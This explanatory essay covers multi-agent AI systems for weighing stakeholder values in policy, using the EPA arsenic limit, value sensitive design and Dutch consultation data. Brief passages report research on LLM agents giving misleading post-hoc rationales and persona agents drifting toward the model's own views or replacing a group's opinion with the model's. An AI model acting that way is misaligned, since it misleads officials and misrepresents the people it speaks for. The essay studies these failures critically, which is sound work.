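# Multi-agent AI systems for weighing stakeholder values in public policy

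## Weighing stakeholder values in public policy with many AI agents

Multi-agent AI systems for public policy assign a separate program to each person, group or value that a decision affects, then combine the programs' outputs into advice for an official. Researchers build them from two older fields, the engineering of interacting software agents and the mathematics of voting. The systems are appealing because many public decisions depend on disagreements that more data will not settle. The limit on arsenic in American tap water is a useful example because the government published its calculations.

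### The arsenic limit

Arsenic gets into well water from rocks and soil, and at high doses it causes bladder and lung cancer. The US Public Health Service set a limit of 50 parts per billion (ppb) in 1942, which stood until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut it to 10 in January 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2010) describes how the agency chose the new limit. The law requires the EPA to first set a health goal, which is zero for a carcinogen with no known safe dose. The agency must then set an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. The EPA judged 3 ppb feasible for large water systems but decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. It proposed 5 ppb and finally chose 10.

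At 10 ppb, the agency expected to prevent 38 to 56 cancers a year, 21 to 30 of them fatal, at a cost of about $181 million a year. To compare the benefits with the cost, it had to put a dollar value on preventing a death. EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001), a notice requesting public comment, uses $6.1 million per "statistical life", meaning the value of many small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided. The agency had no figure for nonfatal cancers, so it used an estimate of $607,000 for avoiding a case of chronic bronchitis. At these values, preventing the cancers is worth between $140 million and $200 million a year, a range that includes the cost. Other assumptions, about rising incomes, the years between exposure and illness, and whether people choose the risk, changed the estimated benefits by anywhere from a 10% increase to a 70% decrease.

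Better research could narrow some of this. The cancer estimates came from a Taiwanese population, and the EPA had to extrapolate down to American levels of exposure. But research can't determine how much a death in twenty years counts against a death now, or whether households in some small towns should pay an average of $327 a year when those on larger systems pay $32 at most. In July 2001 the agency asked the public whether its data would support a limit of 3, 5, 10 or 20 ppb, and that October it confirmed 10.

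Even measuring benefits in money is a choice. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) records that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health gains from cutting fine soot and ozone when writing air rules, saying its earlier figures had given false precision. WGBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) quotes a former Bush administration official who says the agency must consider both costs and benefits, but that no enforceable requirement specifies how.

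### The basic terms

A *stakeholder* is anyone the arsenic limit affects, whether or not they help set it, including a family whose water comes from a town well, the engineer who runs the treatment plant, and a child too young to fill in a survey. A *value* is something general that a person considers important, such as safety or self-determination, and that gives reasons for many particular choices. A *preference* is a ranking or score that a person gives to particular options, here limits of 3, 5, 10 and 20 ppb.

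Suppose two neighbours both rank 20 ppb first, one because she cannot afford a higher water bill and the other because he thinks the town should run its own wells. If the federal government offers to pay for the treatment plant, her ranking probably changes and his probably doesn't. An AI system that stored only their rankings would treat them alike. A *value system* instead describes which values matter to someone, how much each matters, and how far each option serves each value.

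An *agent* is a program that acts or argues based on its own inputs and goals. A *multi-agent system* consists of several interacting agents, none of which has all the information or makes every choice. Many recent agents run on a *large language model* (LLM), an AI model trained on text that can answer, argue and follow instructions in ordinary language. Developers often give an LLM a *persona* to adopt, which is a description of a real or invented person or viewpoint, such as a retired well owner on a fixed income. An *AI representative* speaks or votes for a particular real person, who can object if it misrepresents them, while an invented persona has no such person to object. An *agent-based model* is a simulation in which many agents, here households and water utilities, follow rules such as "buy a filter if the bill exceeds this amount", and their interactions produce the overall outcome.

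An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences or value systems into one collective result, and *social choice theory* is the mathematical study of such rules. The arsenic decision used something like an aggregation rule. The EPA typically judges feasibility by the cost to large water systems, which are fewer than 2% of community systems but serve about 56% of the people. This approach favours cities, whereas counting each water system equally would have favoured small towns, since most of the systems over the new limit served fewer than 500 people. Aggregation can also produce a misleading result. If agents for the city and for the town all settle on 10 ppb, that may reflect what their people want, or it may be *artificial consensus*, which is agreement that comes from the models or the debate format rather than from the agents' starting views.

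A decision-support system gives advice that an official can reject, whereas a decision-making system puts its own output into effect. US air-pollution law already makes this distinction for human advisers. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a case about the limit for fine soot, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit described the roles of the advisers and the agency. A committee of outside experts recommends a limit, and the head of the EPA sets it and must give reasons for any important departure from the committee's advice. Before the 2024 soot rule, a majority of the committee wanted a limit of 8 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre, while a minority thought 10 to 11 protective enough. The head of the EPA chose 9. Although the law forbade considering cost, the court held that picking the number still "necessarily requires the exercise of policy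 judgment".

### The proposal for AI-mediated regulation

*AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, April 2026) proposes giving a system of AI agents a similar advisory role. It argues that regulation, as agencies now practise it, is static, unexplained, open to influence by powerful interests and seen by many citizens as illegitimate. Much of the paper's argument depends on these four complaints, which are not equally strong.

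They argue that finished rules tend toward stasis because changing one means assembling and weighing all the facts again, and mostly well-funded groups can push for that. The arsenic limit fits this description, since it stayed at 50 ppb for nearly sixty years, through a missed deadline in 1989. The soot limit fits less well, because the Clean Air Act requires a thorough review every five years and the D.C. Circuit held that the agency may revise its limits sooner. Politics and litigation have kept the soot limit unsettled. One administration kept it at 12 in 2020, the next cut it to 9, and the one after that asked the court to throw out its own agency's rule. The court refused in June 2026, and industry groups then petitioned the Supreme Court, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*. It's hard to see how recalculating the advice faster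 would have shortened any of that.

The reasons behind major US rules can often be found in public records, so the complaint that they stay in the regulator's mind goes too far for these rules. The judges in the soot case could trace the choice of 9 to a study in which people's average exposure was 9.3, and anyone can look up the value the EPA placed on a statistical life in 2001. But this information is hard to find, and a resident of a town with bad water would have to dig through the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules, to get it.

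On influence, Hofweber and colleagues cite Louisiana's "Cancer Alley", where poorer residents live with carcinogenic air despite many efforts at regulation. They also make the subtler point that even an honest regulator hears organised groups more vividly than scattered individuals. There is a mild example in the arsenic record. According to the EPA notice, many comments on cost relied on a single report from the water utilities' research foundation, which no household could have commissioned. The foundation's later update put the cost at $345 million to $585 million a year. On legitimacy, Hofweber and colleagues argue that people who believe officials settle rules behind closed doors will trust the government less and comply less. For this they rely on earlier scholarship and present no measurements of their own.

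The remedy is a set of agents, each modelling the preferences and interests of one stakeholder group. People first enter their preferences through a website or phone app, as a yes or no, a ranking or something richer, and their group's agent learns from these answers. Existing participation platforms such as CONSUL and Decidim could serve as a starting point. The system then combines the groups' preferences using an aggregation rule that fits the value at stake. Majority voting favours the majority, while a rule that gives more say to those who stand to lose most favours fairness (the paper's example is where to put a cluster of power plants). The system bases its recommendation on the result, the known facts and the law.

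The regulator may follow the recommendation or reject it. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that rejecting it could require a public justification. They also want the system and its aggregation method to be public, so that stakeholders can check whether and how their preferences counted. If a new study finds arsenic more harmful, or society comes to care more about small towns, the system runs again with the new facts or a new aggregation method and notifies the regulator that the old decision no longer holds.

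The proposal does not specify who should decide which value the rule serves. This is a large gap, since the choice of rule can determine the limit. An official who wanted a limit of 20 ppb but could not defend it openly might look for a rule that yields 20. The best defence of the proposal is probably that the choice of rule would at least be visible, unlike the practice of judging feasibility by large water systems.

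The D.C. Circuit has repeated the Supreme Court's reading that the Clean Air Act "unambiguously bars cost considerations" when the EPA sets national limits on soot and similar pollutants. Hofweber and colleagues are therefore wrong about these limits when they write that the EPA, in carrying out the Act, has to trade pollution against economic impact. The agency may weigh cost when it limits arsenic in water, though. A system for soot would have to set aside every preference that rests on cost, and it would need people's reasons as well as their rankings to identify those preferences.

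### Separate agents or one large model

Hofweber and colleagues think a simpler design, in which one strong LLM receives the statute, the science and all the public comments and returns a number, would make things worse. In their view, a single model would be even more inscrutable than a human regulator. Models such as Claude and GPT are proprietary and opaque to the public, and they can carry biases. When such a model gives reasons for a decision, it is unclear whether those reasons determined the decision or the model produced them afterwards to justify it.

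Some research supports the worry about stated reasons, but not enough to dismiss those reasons entirely. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that LLMs can produce coherent but misleading rationales, and that asking for an explanation may itself alter the decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behavior, and found that they do. However, about 7% of the explanations from leading models led every predictor to the wrong answer, as did about 15% of those from two small models. The stated reasons are therefore informative, but even 7% is a high rate of badly misleading explanations for public decisions.

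Using separate agents and an explicit rule makes the process easier to check. The well owners' agent can keep a record of what well owners asked for, and anyone with access to the agents' records can rerun the rule on them, though this may not amount to explaining the recommendation. However, a developer today would most likely build all the agents on the same LLM, so they would share the same tendencies even though they represent different stakeholders.

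*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) examines the tendency of agents in policy debates to converge on the same option whatever value they are supposed to defend, using child welfare and urban housing as test cases. It describes the result as "the same reasoner asked to wear different hats". Convergence is a failure in a debate meant to map where different values lead, though it can be a good sign in a debate about facts. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites related findings from other groups that agents with assigned political positions drifted toward the model's own leanings as a debate went on, and that populations of interacting agents developed collective biases that no single agent had.

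Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, put a number on the loss of independence. They had ten agents, all running on one small open model, bet on factual questions that each offered a right and a wrong answer. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. For N agents with error correlation ρ, the effective number of independent forecasters is

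N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which for ten agents comes to about 1.4. As N grows the expression approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand such agents would also be worth about 1.4, and runs with 5 to 40 agents agreed with the formula. Giving the agents distinct roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, raised the figure from about 1.6 to 2. Mixing two families of models brought it to about 2.2. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to the training stage in which developers tune a model toward answers that people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, that stage took the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75.

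The figure of 1.4 does not carry over to stakeholder agents, because the models tested were mostly small and answered questions with an answer key, while a resident's view of her water bill has no correct answer to check against. The role result is still discouraging, since a role is similar to a stakeholder persona and using ten roles added less than one extra forecaster would.

Using models from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although some answers may have leaked into the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, so the problem may not fade as models improve. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts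 Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers or model families can overstate a system's diversity, and recommends measuring how the models behave instead.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) challenges claims that models agree "too much". It shows that such judgments depend on how one assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions one includes. For example, even independent models would often agree on easy questions, because they would answer them correctly. This weakens any single figure for correlation, but it does little to help a town whose agent has, unnoticed, replaced the town's opinion with the model's.

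A better answer for Hofweber and colleagues is that their agents need not be LLMs. They call for separate preference models that learn from what stakeholders enter, and they contrast this approach with large language models. An agent that only stores and reports a ranking has no opinions of its own to drift toward. Older designs also worked without LLMs. For example, *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposed a moral component for autonomous machines that treats each stakeholder as a source of arguments and uses formal logic to find an agreement and explain it. The objection about shared faults is therefore stronger the more an LLM guesses on people's behalf. It barely applies to a system that counts submitted rankings, but it is serious for one that generates the views of an imaginary well owner.

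### Two meanings of "value-sensitive"

Hofweber and colleagues call their design value-sensitive, meaning that the proper aggregation rule depends on the value people hope to realise in a collective decision. This is narrower than the older use of the phrase in value sensitive design, a method for developing technology in which designers find out what stakeholders care about and let it shape the product from the start. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) gives the narrower sense some support, because it treats aggregation itself as value-laden and finds it plausible that different methods will benefit different stakeholders.

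A project can consult stakeholders without disclosing the values built into its aggregation rule, or the reverse. One team could interview well owners, build an app around their concerns, and then average everyone's scores without mentioning that an average lets many small gains in the city outweigh a heavy loss in a village. Another team could announce a rule that protects the worst-off but never ask them what they count as a loss. A system is fully *value-sensitive* when its developers state the values it serves, including those in its aggregation rule, and people can change them.

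### From proposal to working parts

According to the proposal, developers had applied multi-agent systems in numerous other areas, but nobody had built one of this kind to help with regulation. Research systems have since come closer. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (September 2026) presented a set of LLM agents with stakeholder personas that deliberate on policy scenarios. The system identifies who a scenario affects and gives decision-makers the rationale and numerical indicators behind each position. The researchers criticize earlier tools for delivering a single consensus outcome, so their system would show an official the disagreements along with any preferred option.

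A complete system would need most of these parts, roughly in this order:

1. a way to find the people a policy affects and learn what they value
2. a record of those values that a computer can use
3. a simulation of what the policy would do
4. predictions of what each person would choose
5. AI representatives that deliberate for individual people
6. debates between agents that stand for groups or values
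7. a method for combining many value systems into shared ones
8. a voting rule for choosing among policies
9. protection against manipulation, an explanation the public can check, and a person who answers for the result

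## Deciding whose values count and what the values are

Before an agent can represent a group, someone has to decide which groups there are and what they value. The best-known method for this is value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing for software in the 1990s. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning (2006) count everyday things such as morning tea as values, but concentrate on those with moral weight, such as privacy and autonomy.

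### Three kinds of investigation

Designers who use the method go back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In a *conceptual* investigation, they ask whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. In an *empirical* investigation, they use interviews, surveys and observation to find out how the people affected understand and rank those values. In a *technical* investigation, they examine which values the system's features help or hinder. For example, blurring the picture in an office video link protects privacy but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is there.

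*Direct stakeholders* use the system or its output, and *indirect stakeholders* are everyone else it affects. Designers often forget the second group. According to Friedman and colleagues, developers have often designed computerised medical records for hospitals, doctors and insurers, with too little regard for patients' privacy. One project tested large office screens that showed a live view of a public plaza. The people crossing the plaza had not agreed to be shown, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. Men on the plaza were more often concerned about the cameras than men who watched the screens, while women's answers did not differ between the two groups.

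For interviews, the main advice is to keep asking "why?". Friedman and colleagues imagine an older person who dislikes video monitoring at home. When first asked why, the person doesn't mind the family knowing there are visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When asked why again, the person says that a new friend is none of the family's business. The person therefore values both reassuring relatives and keeping some things private.

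### Fairness in a housing policy

Friedman and colleagues also applied the method to UrbanSim, a simulation that predicts how a city will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. The team separated the values it would build into the software from the values that stakeholders might hold. It built in accountability, democracy and fairness. It defined fairness as not discriminating against any group or favouring one means of transport. It treated affordable housing, property rights and minimal government intervention as stakeholder values. Users could judge each policy by the indicators they cared about, such as the degree of poverty segregation.

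Fairness in this sense concerns how the software treats people and doesn't determine what a fair housing policy would be. Suppose a city must decide whether to allow apartment towers around a new rail station, in a district of old, cheap rental buildings. The direct stakeholders are the planners and council members who will read the system's advice, and any residents who enter their views. The indirect stakeholders include the other tenants, their children, the landlords, and people elsewhere who would move into the towers. Interviews would probably show that nearly all of them want a fair policy but mean different things by "fair".

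Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes a tool for getting from such a word to something a city can build or check. It has three levels. A *value* is the most general statement of what is desirable, a *norm* says what respecting that value means in a particular setting, and a *design requirement* makes the norm specific. Here are three readings of fairness for the station district, with invented figures:

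| What "fair" means | Norm | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The same rules apply to everyone | All landowners near the station get the same building rights | One height limit for every plot within 500 metres |
| Those in greatest need come first | New homes go first to people who cannot afford current rents | A fifth of new flats at rents a low-income household can pay |
| Nobody pays for other people's gains | No tenant has to leave the district because of the towers | A nearby flat at the old rent for every tenant whose building comes down |

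These are three different policies, and they can obstruct one another. If rehousing every tenant makes the towers unprofitable, nobody builds the cheap flats either. The choice of reading also affects how detailed the simulation must be, because district averages cannot show whether particular tenants had to leave. Similarly, the UrbanSim team needed a finer map to model walking than to model car traffic.

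Officials can also work upwards from an existing rule, such as one parking space per flat, by asking what it is for. Working down from a value takes more judgement because more than one norm or requirement will fit. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* cites Van de Poel's own remark that the process "is hardly deductive".

### General lists and local ones

Designers can take their values from a general list or from what people say about the specific decision. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz built the most widely used general list from people's ratings of how important different values are, collected in many cultures. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, consider it a good starting point for AI systems. The list covers any decision and records which values tend to conflict, such as achievement and benevolence.

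They also give an example of how little such a list can reveal about a particular choice. One person defends a polluting factory because it brings jobs to the community, and another opposes it because its pollution harms the community. Both are arguing from concern for others, so an official could not tell from a high score on that value which side either of them is on.

A ready-made list of values can also favour one side of a dispute. Friedman and colleagues offer thirteen values that often matter in technology, and they stress that the list is incomplete. It includes "ownership and property" but not affordable housing, so a landlord in the station district would find the relevant claim already named, while a tenant would have to argue from the broad heading of "human welfare". Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, accept that any list risks favouring the groups whose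 values it includes. They reprint the thirteen anyway, partly because each project would otherwise have to define its values from scratch.

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) favours values that people define for the decision at hand. Someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic, and a general ranking would miss this. A local list for the station district might include "staying near family", which none of the thirteen headings quite captures. But a local list contains only what the participants thought to mention, and current residents at a meeting may never bring up the people on the housing waiting list. It seems sensible to build the list from the debate and then check it for gaps against a general one.

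### Identify, estimate, aggregate

Identifying the values relevant to a decision is the first step in what Liscio and colleagues call *value inference*. The system then estimates how each stakeholder ranks those values and aggregates the results into a collective value system. It works from people's choices and the reasons they give, because answers to questionnaires about values in the abstract are often hypothetical and don't match how people behave.

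Mistakes in the first step affect every later one. If "staying near family" is missing from the list of values, a tenant who cares about little else will appear to care about whatever remains, and the collective result will still look complete. Liscio and colleagues sketch how software might catch such a mistake. In their example, a woman called Amber joins an online debate about COVID-19 rules, and her estimated value system differs greatly from society's. Her agent checks whether the list lacks something she cares about, whether the system misinterpreted her behaviour, and whether the comparison with society is itself wrong. It might then ask her why she voted for a particular proposal. Amber may simply disagree with most people, in which case the difference should stay. This is a plan for future research, and nobody had tested it with real participants.

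Automation mainly adds scale. Workshops need a human moderator and usually involve few people, while language software can sort a very large number of comments by the values they express. If 40 of 10,000 commenters raise a particular concern, a workshop of twenty randomly chosen commenters has about a 92% chance of including none of them, whereas software that processes every comment could find the concern.

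But in the method that Liscio and colleagues cite for finding context-specific values, participants only supplied the text, and a small group of experts chose the values. Liscio and colleagues consider this a weakness and want a representative set of stakeholders to take an active part. They also doubt that software can identify values on its own, because people are often unaware of their values until a concrete case or a conversation brings them out.

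### People missing from the list

Manders-Huits, in *Designing for Moral Identity in Information Technology*, objects that designers must work out who the stakeholders are before value sensitive design can begin. Friedman and colleagues concede that for some systems every human being is arguably an indirect stakeholder. As a rule of thumb, they give priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. In the station district, that covers both two hundred tenants who may lose their homes and fifty thousand commuters who would save a few minutes a day, but the rule provides no way to weigh one group against the other.

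Young children and older people with limited cognitive abilities cannot easily speak for themselves. Friedman and colleagues recommend representatives from these groups or, failing that, advocates. The future occupants of the towers are harder to reach because nobody yet knows who they are. Van de Poel warns that a compromise negotiated by stakeholders may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect marginalised people and future generations.

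An AI developer can easily fill such gaps by inventing a persona for each missing group, and a system such as KITA AI picks the affected groups automatically. Friedman and colleagues saw two problems with personas long before language models could play them. First, designers give each persona traits that fit together neatly, which encourages stereotypes. Second, real people belong to several groups at once. For example, a planner who works on the station may also rent a flat beside it. Friedman and colleagues therefore let one persona belong to several groups, which helps with the second problem more than the first.

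### One word with several meanings

People can disagree about what even a precise-sounding value means. Van de Poel distinguishes three ideas of privacy and shows that each would lead to a different health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app needs settings that let users decide who sees what and change their minds later. If it means that information should flow only where appropriate, for example to one's doctor but not one's employer, the designers must build those norms into the app beforehand.

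Expressing a value as a formula still requires someone to choose the formula. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, points out that economists measure income inequality in many ways, including the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index. The Gini index uses the whole income distribution, while the Palma ratio divides the income share of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%. Suppose a housing subsidy moves money from upper-middle to lower-middle households without moving anyone into or out of those two groups. The Gini index would fall and the Palma ratio would stay the same, so a system using the Gini index would rate the policy as reducing inequality, while a system using the Palma ratio would not.

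Osman argues that a system should learn what a value means from the stakeholders. In a project with a Barcelona hospital, doctors mark whether an action in a patient's case promotes or harms each of four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and justice. An algorithm then searches for the formulas that best fit their answers. This is a good way to find out what the doctors mean by justice, but their patients may mean something else. Similarly, a housing formula learned from planners would capture the planners' meaning, which residents may not share.

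### Values that change

Hofweber and colleagues want their system to be run again when society comes to care more about a value. That covers only one of the five kinds of change that Van de Poel describes. Society may also take up a new value, as it did with sustainability in the later twentieth century. An old value may become relevant to a technology because of an unexpected side effect. People may revise what a value means. Google Glass, a camera worn like spectacles, made people feel watched even when it wasn't recording, so privacy came to involve physical space as well as data. The same value may also need new requirements, as safety did when shipbuilders moved from steel to plastics.

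Adjusting a value's weight is enough only when its importance has changed; if its meaning has changed, someone has to consult people again. Tzeng and Dignum add that people often compromise temporarily and later return to their values. A tenant who accepts a smaller flat to stay near a sick parent may still care about space, which a system that updated after every choice would miss.

### Values without a common scale

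A city must decide how many minutes a family's home is worth before it can weigh that home against a commuter's ten minutes by simple addition. Cost-benefit analysis makes such conversions openly, as the EPA did when it put a dollar figure on a statistical life. Van de Poel lists three alternatives. Designers can set a minimum for each value and accept any option that meets them all, look for different requirements that still respect both values, or invent something new. Setting minimums avoids converting one value into another, but whoever sets them still makes much the same judgement.

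Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, an account of a 2020 lecture by Van de Poel, describes a value conflict that engineers resolved through invention. Dutch engineers planned to close off the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet, completely with a dam to protect the land behind it. Fishermen, water sports enthusiasts and environmental groups objected that the saltwater ecosystem would disappear. The engineers then designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which kept the land safe and the water salty, although no city can count on finding a solution like this.

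Value sensitive design handles conflicts between people with a technique called *value dams and flows*. Designers leave out features that some stakeholders strongly oppose and include those that most people want. This may work for office software, but in housing it would give a near-veto to any group that objects loudly enough, including homeowners who want no towers.

### Choices that designers make unnoticed

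Someone has to choose the groups, the definitions and the minimums, often the people building the system. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* notes that AI guidelines too often describe values vaguely, leaving developers to interpret them. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* adds that dividing the work into three investigations can give the impression that designers may define the key values before studying local needs.

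Alan Borning, who helped create value sensitive design, made a version of this complaint with Michael Muller in 2012. They argued that the method's practitioners tend to write in an impersonal voice that gives them more authority than they have earned. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, agree and want designers to state their own principles at the start. The UrbanSim team named the values it was building in, so critics could at least dispute them. Designers of a policy system could go further by publishing a table like the one above that lists the readings they rejected and who rejected them.

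### The missing ethical standard

A published choice can still be a bad one, and critics say that value sensitive design has no way to tell good choices from bad. Jacobs and Huldtgren quote Manders-Huits's charge that it cannot separate genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". For example, some residents of the station district might value keeping out people of another race. Valuing this does not make it right, but a method that takes its moral guidance from whatever stakeholders value seems to have no grounds for excluding it. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, which concerns technology for older adults, calls this the method's main limitation.

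Friedman and Hendry reply that they deliberately let each project choose its ethical theory. Designers have used the method with care ethics in one case and just war theory in another. They argue that the method also has moral content of its own, because requiring designers to consider indirect stakeholders gives moral standing to everyone the technology affects. Van de Poel notes that other critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that the method assumes too many universal values. He thinks it would be a mistake to commit to one theory, since people disagree about morality. He wants stakeholders and designers to examine together whether there are good reasons for each proposed value. That could exclude the racist preference, but only if the participants reason well.

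As a middle course, Jacobs and Huldtgren propose that designers adopt a small set of principles, such as respect for autonomy, that Kantians and utilitarians can both accept for different reasons. They admit that people rank and interpret such principles differently. In the station district, agreeing on a principle of justice would still leave open which of the table's three readings of fairness to use. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of methods in this area, also observes that their proposal leaves the choice of theory to the designer, which was the original problem.

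The critics are right that the method does not choose between values, but this matters less for advice to a public official than for a company's product. The law already rules out acting on some preferences, such as excluding people from housing by race or considering cost when setting soot limits, and an elected council can be held accountable for many of the remaining choices. There is little experience to show how well this would work. Van de Poel finds few good examples of designers who pursued several values throughout a project and then had the result systematically evaluated. He adds that there is still no good method for checking whether a finished design serves its intended values.

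## Describing a person's values in a form a computer can use

Once designers have a list of values, a program still needs a record of what each person makes of them. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, build that record from four elements:

1. V, the values relevant to the decision
2. O, the options people can choose from
3. VO, a matrix with a row for each value and a column for each option, recording how the person thinks the option bears on the value
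4. R, the person's ranking or weighting of the values

The value system of person i can be written as ⟨V, O, VOᵢ, Rᵢ⟩. Everyone in a consultation shares the values V and the options O, but each person has their own matrix VOᵢ, which relates the values to the options, and their own ranking Rᵢ. In the simplest version, a cell of the matrix is 1 if the value is relevant to the option and 0 if it isn't. A richer version uses numbers from −1 to 1, so that an option can also count against a value.

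### Why a ranking is not enough

Two people can rank their values identically and still disagree because their matrices differ. Lera-Leri and colleagues give the example of a funeral, where Western mourners show respect by wearing black and Asian mourners by wearing white. They find the same pattern in the European Values Study, a large survey. They set a country's weight on religiosity to the share of citizens who consider religion important, and assign the remaining weight to permissiveness. The weight on permissiveness is 0.76 in Denmark and 0.74 in Estonia, so the two countries have almost the same priorities. But parenthood by same-sex couples scores 0.46 on permissiveness in Denmark and −0.23 in Estonia. These numbers are crude, since the permissiveness scores come from the answers of non-religious people, and Lera-Leri and colleagues offer them only as an illustration.

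People can also disagree when their rankings and their matrices are both the same. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares two routes for a car trip, using scores where closer to zero is better. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If a driver counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability, the city totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so she takes the highway even though the city route is better on the value she cares about most. If another driver counts efficiency three times as much, the totals are −7.4 and −7.5, so he takes the city route. Both drivers rank efficiency first and agree on every score, so they differ only in their weights. The right weights also depend on the units, because measuring time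 in minutes instead of hours would make efficiency count sixty times as much if the weights stayed the same.

### Points and reasons in Súdwest-Fryslân

Dutch researchers have tried to fill in such records for real residents. In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in a *Participatory Value Evaluation*, an online consultation in which people choose among policy options and explain their choices. It was held for the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, which was preparing an energy policy and wanted to avoid the public resistance that earlier projects had met. The organisers developed six options with a panel of 45 citizens, and each participant had 100 points to divide among the options.

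| Option | Mean points |
|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 |
| 3. The market decides | 9.39 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 |
| 5. Storage, making the area the country's battery | 12.96 |
| 6. Becoming a major energy supplier for the country | 4.71 |

The means add up to about 93, presumably because some people did not allocate all their points. An official can see from these figures that residents lean towards municipal leadership, but cannot see why they do.

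Participants could also write a reason for each option they had given points to. In total, 876 people wrote 3,229 reasons, and the other 500 wrote none. Four annotators read the reasons and agreed on a list of 18 values. Later studies kept the five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership (someone clearly in charge), cooperation, and self-determination.

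### From points to a ranking

Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, devised a way to turn one participant's points and reasons into a ranking of the five values. Everyone starts with the same matrix, in which a value is relevant to an option if at least 20 of all the reasons written for that option mentioned it. A value's score is the sum of the points that the person gave to the options it is relevant to:

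score(v) = Σₒ VO(v, o) × points(o)

In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, an extended version of the study, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) work through the case of someone who gives the six options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points.

| Value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
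| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

Nature and landscape, for example, gets 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. Leadership and cooperation tie at 80. If one of the person's written reasons mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, the program puts cooperation ahead. If the reasons mention both or neither, the tie stands.

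These scores depend heavily on the starting matrix. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so it comes first or ties for first whatever a person chooses. Options 1 and 2 have a 1 in every row, so points given to them raise all five values equally and don't help rank the person's values. On average, people gave more than half their points to those two options. The scores also depend on the cut-off of 20. Only 17 of the reasons for option 4 mentioned cooperation, so that cell should be 0, but the 2022 paper printed a 1 there. With a 1, cooperation would score 100 in the example and tie for first place.

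### Letting the reasons correct the points

Siebert and colleagues deal with this by editing each person's matrix to fit what that person wrote. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deliberating. On this view, residents who care about nature should mention it when they explain a choice that affects it. So when a resident's points conflict with their written reasons, the method follows the reasons.

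Suppose the person in the example justifies option 1 by citing the need for leadership and option 2 by citing self-determination. In the starting matrix, both values are relevant to both options, so the comment on option 1 implies that leadership matters more than self-determination, and the comment on option 2 implies the reverse. The program removes this conflict by setting self-determination to 0 for option 1 and leadership to 0 for option 2.

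It then looks for conflicts between the points and the reasons. The current ranking puts cost-effectiveness, nature and cooperation above leadership, yet the person mentioned only leadership when explaining option 1. The program sets the other three to 0 for that option, does the same for option 2, and recalculates.

| Value | Points alone | After comparing reasons | After comparing points with reasons |
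|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Leadership | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 40 | 40 |

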